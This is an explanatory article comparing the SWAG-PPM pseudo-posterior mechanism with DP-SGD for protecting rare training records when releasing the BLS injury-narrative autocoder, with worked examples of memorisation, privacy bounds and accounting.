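# Posterior-sampling differential privacy and DP-SGD as protection for rare training records

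## Why rare records are at risk and what differential privacy promises

Differentially private machine learning addresses how to train a model on confidential records and release it without exposing any one of them. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) faces this problem with its autocoder, a text classifier that assigns standard codes to narratives from the bureau's injury survey. Employers write a short narrative for each case that led to days off work or a change of duties, giving the worker's job title, what the worker was doing, what happened, and what object or substance caused the harm. *Privacy Preserving Autocoders* (Chew, Savitsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the autocoder assigns about 85% of all codes. BLS refuses outside requests for a copy because a federal confidentiality law requires it to protect what respondents submit, and a released neural network can leak information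 about its training data.

Some narratives describe an accident that appears only once in the file, such as a fall into a grain dryer, and anyone who knows the employer may be able to identify the worker. The bureau needs to know whether it can release the network and still protect such reports, and how much accuracy it would lose. Two methods could provide this protection. DP-SGD limits each record's effect at every training step and adds noise to obscure it. The newer SWAG-PPM gives high-loss records less weight and releases one random draw of the network's parameters.

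### Training on unbalanced data

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. For each narrative, it outputs a probability for every possible code. The loss on a record is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct code, measured in nats. The loss is 0.11 nats when that probability is 0.9 and rises to 4.6 nats when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to make the total loss small. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this in small steps. It takes a batch of records (typically 8 to 16 for the autocoder), computes which direction to move the parameters to lower the loss on that batch, moves them a little, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through the whole file is an epoch.

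Because the total counts each record once, a code with 100 records weighs 100 times as much as a code with one. This unevenness is called class imbalance, and injury data have a lot of it. Chew, Williams and colleagues (2025) introduced SWAG-PPM in *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They worked with a public stand-in for the BLS file, which had 86,210 severe-injury reports under 199 codes. They sampled at most 200 reports per code and dropped every code that had a single report, which left 10,692 reports under 153 codes. They used half of these reports for training. Even after this trimming, 49% of the codes had ten or fewer training records. The experiment also excluded the most exposed records, those that were the only examples of their code.

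### Memorisation and extraction

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorisation a formal definition. Take a training algorithm A, a dataset S, and its record i with text xᵢ and label yᵢ. Then

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[the model trained on S predicts yᵢ] − Pr[the model trained on S without record i predicts yᵢ]

where the probability runs over the randomness of training. If a network codes a narrative correctly in 95 of 100 training runs that include it and in 10 of 100 runs that leave it out, its memorisation is 0.85. The definition carries over to any score on the record, such as the probability of the correct label.

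Extraction, in which an attacker recovers the content of a training record from the released model, is different from memorisation, and either can occur without the other. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) constructs one mechanism that memorises a record nobody can extract, and another from which a record can be extracted in full even though no loss-based score detects any memorisation. For the autocoder, memorising the code assigned to a narrative does not mean that an attacker can recover the narrative itself.

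### Why a network memorises rare records

Feldman argued that for many datasets, accurate learning requires memorisation. He modelled each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as the different species of bird seen from different angles. Their frequencies have a long tail, with a few common subpopulations and many rare ones that together make up a sizeable share of the data. In any sample, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If nothing else in the data reveals the label of such a record, a learner can get that subpopulation right only by memorising the one example.

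Whether memorising a rare record helps depends on how common that kind of record is outside the training sample. With n training records, a kind with a frequency of about 1/n will probably appear again, so memorising its one example helps. A one-off record or a labelling mistake will not recur, so memorising it doesn't help. One example is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so a learner has to memorise the useless rare records to get the benefit of the useful ones.

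Feldman turned this into an inequality. Any learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of once-seen records it fails to fit, where τ₁ is the expected population frequency of a kind that appeared once in the sample. His worked example has 50,000 records and 50,000 kinds, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i). About 17% of the records are then the only one of their kind, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and a learner that does not fit these records loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. This is a large loss, since the best achievable error with ten balanced classes is about 15%.

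The argument assumes that the rest of the data does not reveal the label. That is less obviously true for a network like the autocoder, which starts from a language model pre-trained on a great deal of English and may code an odd narrative correctly from what it learned from ordinary ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey that also covers later proofs about one-of-a-kind records, says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets, so the experiments matter.

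Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, ran the first direct test. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and for each image compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, against 2.6 points for removing an equal number of random images. The difference is modest overall but concentrated in particular cases, with 1,298 test images each depending heavily on a single training image. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, removing the influential training images lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the test images that depended on them. Some of the most strongly linked training and test images were near-duplicate photographs,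 which slightly exaggerates the effect.

For text, the closest evidence comes from Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model of the same general type as the autocoder's, and estimated memorisation with an approximation that avoids retraining. On film-review sentences, the most memorised examples were atypical. In the most memorised tenth, 36% of the phrases in negative reviews were positive, compared with 23% for negative reviews in general. Removing the most memorised 30% of the training set lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. This is the direction Feldman's theory predicts, though the losses are much smaller than in his Zipf example.

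If the theory is even roughly right, any privacy method that limits memorisation will lose some accuracy. Feldman and Zhang expected the loss to be largest for under-represented groups.

### Repeated records are a separate risk

Repetition, like rarity, drives memorisation, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) attacked a classifier trained on 10,000 Reddit posts in 100 topics. They planted a canary, an artificial record made of ten random words, in the rarest topic. The attacker had the first nine words and the topic label, tried every word in the vocabulary as the tenth, and kept the 100 words that gave the label the highest probability. With 100 copies of the canary in the training data, the list included the right word in 90% of runs. This fell to 30% with 25 copies and 10% with ten, against 0.6% for random guessing.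 The high rates came only when the researchers had also planted variants of the canary under other topics. They did not test fewer than ten copies, so the experiment does not show what happens to a narrative that occurs once.

Repetition raises the risk that a language model will leak a training record, but a record that appears only once can leak too. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models against their complete training corpora. Most of the long verbatim passages that appeared without a prompt were duplicated boilerplate such as licences and code. But 6.6% of the unprompted outputs of one model, Comma, contained a copied passage of at least 50 tokens (words or word pieces) that occurs only once in the corpus.

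Dataset size also matters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained text generators on deduplicated datasets of different sizes. With very small training sets, they could extract every sequence from its first 32 tokens. With large ones, they could extract training texts no more often than texts outside the training data, so the remaining extractions were ordinary good prediction. An injury classifier with a few thousand training records has a relatively small training set, though it outputs codes rather than sentences.

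### The promise of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) puts a limit on what the presence of one record can do to the output of a computation. Call two datasets neighbours if one is the other with a single record removed. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

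Here M is the whole training procedure and its output is the released network. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Delta (δ) is an allowance for outcomes that break the limit. It has to be very small, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

Adding noise to a count can satisfy the definition. Suppose BLS wants to publish the number of reports in its file that mention a grain dryer, and the true number is 1. Without that report it would be 0. Adding or removing one record changes a count by at most 1, which is called the count's sensitivity. BLS adds noise from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose density at z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Moving the centre of this distribution from 0 to 1 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the noisy count satisfies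 the definition with δ = 0.

An attacker who guesses that the report is in the file whenever the published number exceeds 0.5 is wrong 30% of the time at ε = 1 and 7% of the time at ε = 4. The noise has the same average size whatever the true count, so it distorts counts of rare things most. At ε = 1 that average size is 1, which hardly affects a count of 100 but obscures a count of 1.

The same guarantee limits memorisation. Che and colleagues proved that when δ = 0 and neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, memorisation measured with any score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed tanh(ε/2). The table lists this limit alongside the count and the greatest certainty an observer starting from even odds can reach about whether a record is present.

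| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | Observer's highest certainty | Error rate of the guess from the count | Ceiling on memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 48% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 30% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 7% | 0.96 |

At ε = 4, close to the values in the comparison between SWAG-PPM and DP-SGD, the guarantee alone rules out very little. A real attack may be much less successful than the guarantee allows, but that has to be tested by experiment. The guarantee also covers only a single record, so if the same narrative appears in k records, the simple rule multiplies ε by k. Che and colleagues showed that the exact ceiling on memorisation is somewhat lower than this rule implies, but repeated text is still less protected.

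The sensitivity of a count is 1 for any dataset. But removing a record changes a model's total loss by that record's own loss, which has no upper limit because the probability of the correct code can be arbitrarily close to zero. The global sensitivity, the maximum change over all possible datasets, is therefore infinite. The local sensitivity, the maximum change for the dataset in hand, might be 8 nats. Much of the dispute depends on which of these two sensitivities a method uses.

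### Likelihood, prior and posterior

SWAG-PPM comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the parameters themselves as uncertain. The likelihood of θ is the probability that a model with those parameters gives to the observed labels, multiplied over all the records. Its logarithm is the total loss with the sign reversed, so minimising the loss and maximising the likelihood are the same thing. The prior is a probability distribution over θ chosen before seeing the data. The posterior combines them:

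p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(D₁ | θ) · p(D₂ | θ) · … · p(Dₙ | θ)

Suppose there are only two candidate networks, equally probable, and one more record arrives. The first network gives the record's label a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.05. The odds become ten to one in favor of the first network, and its posterior probability rises from 50% to 91%. Posterior sampling releases one network drawn at random with these probabilities, so the draw supplies the randomness that DP requires. The difficulty is that a record can shift the odds greatly when some networks give its label a very low probability.

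### The two positions

Chew and colleagues argue that the risk lies in high-loss records, so a method should reduce their weight and leave common records at almost full weight. In their test, SWAG-PPM kept far more accuracy than DP-SGD at a similar epsilon.

The argument for DP-SGD is that its guarantee holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets and any network, because the method caps the effect of each record whatever that record contains. On this view, the loss of accuracy is justified because DP-SGD gives protection that SWAG-PPM, whose epsilon is computed from the particular dataset being used, does not yet provide.

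The disagreement comes down to five points:

1. whether the two epsilons mean the same thing;
2. whether the low weights fall on the records that a network memorises;
3. whether the theory of posterior sampling applies to overparameterised networks, which have far more parameters than training records;
4. what the accuracy comparison shows, above all for rare classes;
5. what experiments and proofs have established about extraction under each method.

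## The case for sampling from a weighted posterior

Terrance Savitsky of BLS, Matthew Williams and Robert Chew of the research institute RTI International, and their co-authors want BLS to be able to release the autocoder itself. They think adding noise is a poor way to protect it. In their 2024 talk, Chew and colleagues gave two objections. Noise can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of people. Adding it also requires knowing how much one record can change the result, which is very hard to work out for something as complicated as training a network, so the usual methods add noise at every intermediate step instead. They propose choosing the released network at random from many candidates, with better candidates more likely to be chosen.

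### Random selection in place of noise

The standard tool for this is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. Each possible output θ gets a score u(D, θ) for how well it suits the dataset D. Let Δ be the most that one record can change any score. The mechanism draws θ with probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(D, θ) / 2Δ)

and this draw satisfies differential privacy with that ε and with δ = 0.

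Chew and colleagues explained the idea with an office poll on which day staff usually come in. Suppose 41 of 100 people say Wednesday and 27 name the next most popular day. Drawing a day in proportion to its votes would give Wednesday only 41% of the time. It would also break the privacy guarantee, because a day with a single vote could be drawn only if that voter took part. The exponential mechanism uses the vote counts as scores. One person changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 Wednesday's 14-vote lead makes it e^(14/2), or about 1,100, times as likely as the runner-up. The mechanism almost always gives the right answer, and no single voter has much effect on the odds.

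For a network, the candidates are all possible parameter settings, and a natural score is the log-likelihood. If the prior supplies the starting probabilities, the exponential mechanism with this score is the same as sampling from a Bayesian posterior. *Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) shows that a statistician who already samples from a posterior gets some differential privacy without adding noise, as long as no record's log-likelihood can be arbitrarily large or small. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2013) had already connected posterior sampling to differential privacy, and the pseudo-posterior work builds on its version of the bound.

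### Where ε = 2Δ comes from

Take a dataset D and the same dataset D′ without record j. Write Z(D) for the normalising constant, the number that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one posterior by the other cancels the prior and every record except j:

p(θ | D) / p(θ | D′) = p(Dⱼ | θ) × Z(D′) / Z(D)

Suppose the log-likelihood of any record, under any θ, lies between −Δ and Δ. The likelihood p(Dⱼ | θ) then lies between e^(−Δ) and e^Δ. The ratio Z(D) / Z(D′) is the average of that likelihood over the posterior without record j, so it lies in the same range, and so does its inverse. The product of the two factors is therefore at most e^(2Δ), which is the definition of differential privacy with ε = 2Δ and δ = 0. One Δ comes from the record's own likelihood and the other from the normalising constant.

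Wang and colleagues got 4B instead, where B is their limit on the log-likelihood. Their neighbouring datasets differ by one replaced record, which can change each factor by up to e^(2B).

For a classifier, the bound of 2Δ is looser than it needs to be when a record is removed. The probability of a code never exceeds 1, so the record's likelihood can only lower the ratio and the normalising constant can only raise it. The ratio therefore stays between e^(−Δ) and e^Δ, and an exact draw would satisfy ε = Δ. Replacing a record requires the full 2Δ. Savitsky and his co-authors use 2Δ throughout because their earlier models described continuous quantities such as income, for which a likelihood can exceed 1.

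In the earlier example of two candidate networks, the one that fitted the new record worse had a loss of 3.0 nats. Adding the record cut that network's posterior probability from 50% to 9%, a factor of 5.5. The tighter bound allows a factor of 20, and the bound e^(2Δ) allows a factor of 400.

### The cost of giving every record the same weight

The bound fixes ε, but an agency will usually want to choose it. The simplest way is to multiply every record's log-likelihood by the same weight, ε/2Δ, which is below 1. This flattens the posterior, makes the draw more random, and lowers ε to the chosen value.

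Wang and colleagues calculated how much this increases variance in large samples from well-behaved models with few parameters. An ordinary posterior draw has twice the variance of the best possible estimate. With the same weight on every record, the variance is 1 + 4B/ε times the best possible, where B is the largest loss and ε is the privacy target. If B is 9 nats and ε is 4, that factor is 10.

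The record that is least probable under the model sets the weight for every record, so a single nearly impossible record reduces the influence of thousands of ordinary ones. If the loss is unbounded, the method fails because ε/2Δ is zero and the data have no effect. Dimitrakakis and colleagues dealt with this by restricting which parameters the prior allows, which is feasible only for simple models. Wang and colleagues briefly suggested giving extreme data points less weight, which they said would also make the estimates more robust to outliers. The pseudo-posterior mechanism develops that suggestion.

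### The pseudo-posterior mechanism

Savitsky, Williams and Hu (2019), in *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism under Asymptotic Differential Privacy*, gave each record a weight wᵢ of its own, between 0 and 1:

p_w(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(D₁ | θ)^w₁ · p(D₂ | θ)^w₂ · … · p(Dₙ | θ)^wₙ

In the two-network example, a weight of 0.5 gives odds of about 3.2 to one (√10) instead of ten to one, so the first network's probability rises to 76% rather than 91%. A weight of 0 leaves it at 50%, as if the record did not exist.

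The derivation of 2Δ carries over with one change. Record i now contributes wᵢ times its log-likelihood, so Δ becomes the largest weighted loss. A record with an enormous loss does no harm to ε if its weight is small enough. The procedure for setting the weights and finding ε has six steps:

1. Fit the ordinary model, with every weight equal to 1, and take many draws of θ from its posterior.
2. Compute the loss of every record under every draw. For each record, keep the largest of these losses, rᵢ.
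3. Rescale these values so that they run from 0 to 1: r̃ᵢ = (rᵢ − min r) / (max r − min r).
4. Set wᵢ = c(1 − r̃ᵢ) + g, cutting off any value below 0 or above 1. The slope c and the shift g are tuning settings, with defaults of 1 and 0.
5. Fit the model again with these weights and take new draws.
6. Find the largest weighted loss over all records and all the new draws. Twice that number is ε.

The agency then releases either one draw from the second fit or synthetic data generated from that draw. It must keep the weights secret because they depend on the confidential records, as Savitsky, Hu and Williams (2022) point out in *Vector-weighted Mechanisms for Utility Maximization under Differential Privacy*.

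The agency chooses c and g, runs the procedure, and then calculates the resulting ε. This ε is measured on one file and a finite set of draws, whereas the derivation above assumed a limit that holds for all possible files and parameters. The derivation also treated the weights as fixed, although they depend on the data.

### Five records worked through

Suppose a file has five records whose largest losses are 0.2, 0.5, 1, 4 and 9 nats. With c = 1 and g = 0, and assuming that the losses stay the same when the model is refitted, the procedure gives these values:

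| Largest loss r (nats) | Lowest probability given to the correct code | Rescaled loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.034 | 0.966 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.432 | 0.568 | 2.27 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The largest weighted loss is 2.27, so ε is 4.55. Without weights, ε would have been 18. Reaching 4.55 with the same weight for every record would require a weight of 0.25. With individual weights, the three ordinary records keep more than 90% of their influence.

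The record with a loss of 4 determines ε. The worst record has no weight at all and contributes nothing. This follows from the form of the rule. If M is the largest loss in the file and m the smallest, a record with loss r gets the weight (M − r)/(M − m), so its weighted loss is

r(M − r) / (M − m)

The product r(M − r) is greatest when r is half of M, where it equals M²/4. As long as m is no more than M/2, the largest weighted loss therefore cannot exceed

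M² / (4(M − m))

For the five records this limit is 2.30, just above the 2.27 in the table. When the smallest loss is close to zero, the limit is about M/4, so ε is at most about M/2, compared with 2M without weighting. The default rule cuts ε by a factor of roughly four or more for any file, but it does not cap ε at a fixed level. A file whose worst loss is 20 nats can still have an ε of about 10.

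Refitting can change the losses, although all of the above assumes that it does not. Lowering a record's weight usually makes the model fit that record less well. If the loss of the fourth record rose from 4 to 6 nats in the second fit, its weighted loss would be 3.41 and ε would be 6.8. The procedure therefore measures the losses again before it computes ε.

### Evidence from household incomes

Savitsky and colleagues compared record weights with a common weight on 6,208 households from the BLS Consumer Expenditure Surveys. Their model generated synthetic family incomes, which are a good test because a few are far higher than the rest, up to about $1.8 million. Without weights, the largest loss was 78.7. Record weights with c = 0.7 and g = 0 reduced it to 10.1. A common weight had to be about 0.13 to reach the same loss.

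At this matched level of privacy, the synthetic incomes from the record-weighted model reproduced the mean and the 90th percentile about as well as those from the unweighted model. The common weight did clearly worse, especially at the 90th percentile. This supports the main claim that targeted weights waste less information. But a largest weighted loss of 10.1 means an ε of 20.2 for each synthetic dataset. The researchers generated 20 datasets, so the total ε is about 400, a level at which the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

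The strictest settings they reported, c = 0.5 and g = −0.3, brought the largest weighted loss down to 2.25, or an ε of 4.5 for one dataset. Under those settings no record can have a weight above 0.2, so even the most ordinary household loses at least four fifths of its influence. That is still far better than giving every record the same weight, which would have to be 0.03 to reach the same ε. But with a very skewed file, a moderate ε can require down-weighting every record heavily.

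Another result from the same experiment bears on whether loss is a sensible measure of risk. An older method by the same group sets each household's weight by its isolation, which it measures by counting how many other households fall outside an interval around that household's income. Although this measure does not use the loss, weights based on it reduced the largest loss from 78.7 to 11.17, nearly as far as the loss-based weights did. For incomes, then, the isolated records and the high-loss records are largely the same.

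### Approximating the posterior of a network

The income model was small enough for standard sampling methods, but a network has millions of parameters, and nobody can draw from its exact posterior. Chew and colleagues therefore used SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian). *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG to better estimate the uncertainty in a network's predictions, a purpose unrelated to privacy. It did this by averaging the predictions of many draws.

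SWAG uses the randomness already present in training. SGD settles at one point if the learning rate (the size of each training step) shrinks over time, but if the rate stays high, the parameters keep moving around a region of low loss because each small batch pushes them in a slightly different direction. Earlier theoretical work showed that, under suitable conditions, the positions they visit resemble draws from a posterior. SWAG saves the parameters at the end of each epoch and fits a Gaussian distribution to these snapshots.

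With T snapshots θ₁ to θ_T, the mean is their average:

θ̄ = (1/T) · (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_T)

The covariance describes how far the parameters spread and which of them move together. For a million parameters a full covariance matrix would have a trillion entries, so SWAG combines two cheaper estimates. The diagonal part records how much each parameter varied by itself, as the average of its squared values minus the square of its average:

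Σ_diag = diag( (1/T) · (θ₁² + … + θ_T²) − θ̄² )

The low-rank part captures joint movement. It uses a matrix D̂ with K columns, one for each of the last K snapshots. Each column holds the difference between that snapshot and the running average at the time:

Σ_low-rank = D̂D̂ᵀ / (K − 1)

The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ̄ and covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank). Drawing a network from it takes very little computation. The computer starts at the mean, shifts each parameter by an independent random amount scaled to that parameter's spread, and adds a random mixture of the K saved differences. In experiments by Maddox and colleagues, SWAG captured the shape of the true posterior and estimated uncertainty well compared with several other approximations. A privacy guarantee places a different requirement on the approximation, because ε depends on the worst record under the worst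 draw.

### The rounds of SWAG-PPM

SWAG-PPM combines the two methods. In the injury experiment, Chew and colleagues fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a compact pre-trained language model, on the injury narratives for 10 epochs with a standard optimiser. They then switched to plain SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.01 for 20 more epochs and fitted the first SWAG distribution to the snapshots.

They drew 500 complete networks from this distribution and computed the loss of each of the 5,346 training records under every network, about 2.7 million losses in total. They then calculated each record's weight from its largest loss, with c = 1 and g = 0.

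Training then started again from the pre-trained model, because the network from the first round had learned from every record at full weight. In the second round, the researchers multiplied each record's loss by its weight and again ran 10 epochs of fine-tuning and 20 of SGD before fitting a new SWAG distribution. They took another 500 draws to find the largest weighted loss and obtained an ε of 4.35. If the losses changed little between the two rounds, the M/2 rule implies that the worst record in the first round had a loss of at least 8.7 nats, so some draw gave its correct code a probability of at most about 1 in 6,000. The network for release is a single draw from the second distribution.

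An optional third round tries to recover influence that the rule removed unnecessarily. Only the largest weighted loss affects ε, so any record below that maximum could have a higher weight at no cost. The new weight is

wᵢ′ = k · wᵢ · Δ / Δᵢ

where Δ is the largest weighted loss in the file, Δᵢ is the largest weighted loss of record i, and k is a constant slightly below 1 that leaves some room for error. Weights above 1 go back to 1. In the five-record example with k = 0.95, the three ordinary records return to full weight and the fourth record's weight falls slightly, from 0.568 to 0.54. The formula divides zero by zero for the worst record, so suppose it stays at 0. The largest weighted loss is then 2.16.

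In practice, the third round does not always keep ε level. In the injury experiment, ε rose from 4.35 to 4.81 with almost no gain in accuracy. Savitsky, Hu and Williams had found a similarly small benefit on simulated skewed data and on the salaries of 1,000 people with doctorates. Re-weighting greatly improved the isolation-based weights, because these had down-weighted many low-risk records too much. The loss-based weights were already close to the best the ceiling allowed.

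### Why its advocates prefer it

Chew and colleagues argue mainly that some records are at much greater risk than others. A narrative about a worker who cut a finger with a knife resembles hundreds of others, and every plausible network gives its code a high probability, so adding or removing it barely changes the posterior. If some plausible networks give a narrative's code a probability near zero, that record can greatly change the odds between networks, and an attacker might notice the difference. Chew and colleagues call such records riskier because they differ from what the model predicts, which makes them easier to identify. On this view, a method that treats all records alike makes sacrifices for protection that most of them do not need.

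Common records can therefore keep nearly all their influence. Preiss, Konet and colleagues, in *Practical Differentially Private Deep Learning with SWAG-PPM*, describe this as a shift from global noise to local down-weighting. In the injury data, the down-weighting fell mainly on small classes, which the non-private network already coded badly, and Chew and colleagues think this explains why overall accuracy hardly dropped. But the method gives up some of what the network could have learned about unusual injuries, which is a drawback for people who need codes for them.

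A further argument concerns the privacy budget, the total ε that an agency will accept. DP-SGD protects every training step and must add up the privacy loss from all of them, so longer training means more noise or a larger ε. With posterior sampling, the guarantee covers the released draw. An agency can train for as long as it likes and take 500 or 5,000 draws for its own calculations, if it releases only one and keeps everything else private. A second release would double ε. This reasoning is sound for an exact posterior, because the derivation of 2Δ does not depend on how the sampler produced the draw. SWAG builds its distribution from the training path itself, so the argument also requires that distribution to approximate the posterior well enough.

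The method is also fairly easy to adopt. The weights multiply losses that the training software already computes, so an agency can keep its existing model and optimiser. DP-SGD has to compute a separate gradient for each record and limit its size. Advocates of the weighted method accept that its guarantee is weaker in form than DP-SGD's, and some have worked on a version that censors the likelihood to obtain a strict bound.

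### Tuning, training time and planned use

Because SWAG-PPM gives ε only at the end of a run, a user may have to run it several times to reach an acceptable value. *A Practical Guide to Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Preiss, Konet and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this that focuses on two settings, the number of fine-tuning epochs and the slope c.

Too few fine-tuning epochs leave the parameters far from the region of low loss, so SWAG fits its Gaussian in the wrong place. With too many, the network memorises training records. The slope c controls the overall weight of the records. In the five-record example, halving c to 0.5 halves every weight and lowers ε from 4.55 to 2.27, if the losses stay the same. But it also lowers the weights of the ordinary records to about 0.5, which gives up part of the advantage over a common weight. Changing c also moves and reshapes the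 posterior, so the user has to fine-tune again.

To judge whether a network has trained for long enough, the guide introduces the max-delta plot. The horizontal axis lists the posterior draws, and the vertical axis shows the largest loss of any training record under each draw. Twice the highest point is ε. In their slides on the method, Chew, Preiss and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to DP Deep Learning Using the Pseudo Posterior Mechanism*, describe three patterns:

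- An underfitted network has high values that vary a lot from draw to draw.
- A well-fitted network has low and stable values.
- An overfitted network has low values interrupted by sudden spikes.

A single spike can determine ε, so an overfitted network may look safe under most draws and still get a poor result.

The slides give an example using the injury reports, with targets of an ε of at most 10 and an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) no more than 25% below that of the non-private network. The first run gave an ε of 18.5, which missed the privacy target. The user then varies the number of epochs until the plot looks stable, and lowers c if ε is still too high. If no combination meets both targets, the remaining option is to go back to the people who set them. An ε of 10 is already lenient, since it allows a probability ratio of about 22,000.

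The slides also state that these trial runs cause no privacy loss, because only the final network leaves the agency. This claim goes further than the argument about unreleased draws. The user picks the final settings after looking at results from the confidential file, so the settings also depend on the data, and the formula ε = 2Δ does not account for that dependence.

Preiss and colleagues report that SWAG-PPM with default settings is roughly 40 times slower than non-private training. Each attempt requires at least two full rounds, and each round ends by testing hundreds of draws on the whole training file. This was manageable with 5,346 records. The team is now training a version of the BLS autocoder on about 3 million survey records, about 560 times as many, and aims to release it publicly. They are working on ways to stop the SWAG stage and the sampling early, and on a Python package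 that would let other agencies use the method.

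## The case for clipping and noise at every step

The effect of one record on a finished network is hard to work out, so noise added to the final parameters would have to cover the worst case. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that that much noise would ruin the model, so they limited each record's effect at every training step, where the limit is easy to enforce. They assumed an attacker who knows how the model was trained, has its parameters, and may even control every other record in the file. Anyone who downloaded the autocoder would meet the first two conditions.

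### One step of DP-SGD

The gradient of a record is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the record's loss changes as each parameter changes. Its norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, and measures how hard the record pulls on the network. One step of DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch. Each of the n records enters with probability q = B/n, independently of the others, so a batch has B records on average.
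2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum norm C by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by B and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1. An ordinary report of a knife cut might have a gradient of norm 0.5, which clipping leaves unchanged. The grain-dryer report might have a gradient of norm 20, which clipping shrinks to 1, so its influence on the update falls from 40 times that of the knife cut to twice. A mislabelled or attacker-made record with a gradient norm of 2,000 would also be clipped to 1.

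Removing any record therefore changes the sum by at most C, whatever the file contains. Unlike the total loss, the sum has a finite global sensitivity. The noise multiplier σ is the size of the noise in units of that sensitivity.

### From one step to a whole training run

A standard result for Gaussian noise is that one noisy sum satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if ε is below 1 and σ is at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. With σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε ≈ 0.97.

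Random batches lower this figure. If q is 1%, a given record is absent from 99 steps in 100, and the attacker does not know which ones. The step's ε falls to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), or about 0.016.

Training takes thousands of steps, and adding up the worst-case privacy losses of 10,000 steps gives an ε of 162, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the record to its probability without it. This number depends on the noise and is sometimes negative, so the losses from different steps partly cancel, and their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues built an accountant, a procedure that tracks this total, and tested it on 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It gave an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

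Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, put the calculation into a simpler form. It measures the distance between the two output distributions, with and without the record, by a quantity called the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α above 1. For one noisy sum over the whole file, the divergence is at most α/(2σ²). Divergences add up over steps, and the total after T steps converts to

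ε = Tα/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

for whichever α makes the result smallest. Take 100 steps on the whole file with σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best α is about 20 and ε is 1.23, whereas adding up the single-step values gives 14.3.

*Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) extended the method to random batches, and much private-training software relies on it. Newer accounting methods compute the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically and usually give a slightly smaller ε. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) put the definition and the result for Gaussian noise into a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

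*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports that ε grows roughly in proportion to B√T/(σn). An agency can therefore choose ε, the batch size B and the number of steps T, then use the accountant to calculate the σ it needs before training starts. With SWAG-PPM, the agency learns its ε only after the last round.

### What the guarantee does not depend on

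This argument does not depend on what the network has learned. Clipping works the same way on the random parameters at the start of training as on the tuned ones at the end. The guarantee holds even if training stops early or fails to converge, the model describes the data poorly, or a record is unlike anything else in the file. It also holds when the loss is non-convex, meaning that its surface has many separate valleys, as it does for any deep network. DP-SGD does not approximate a posterior, so the guarantee does not depend on how accurate such an approximation would be.

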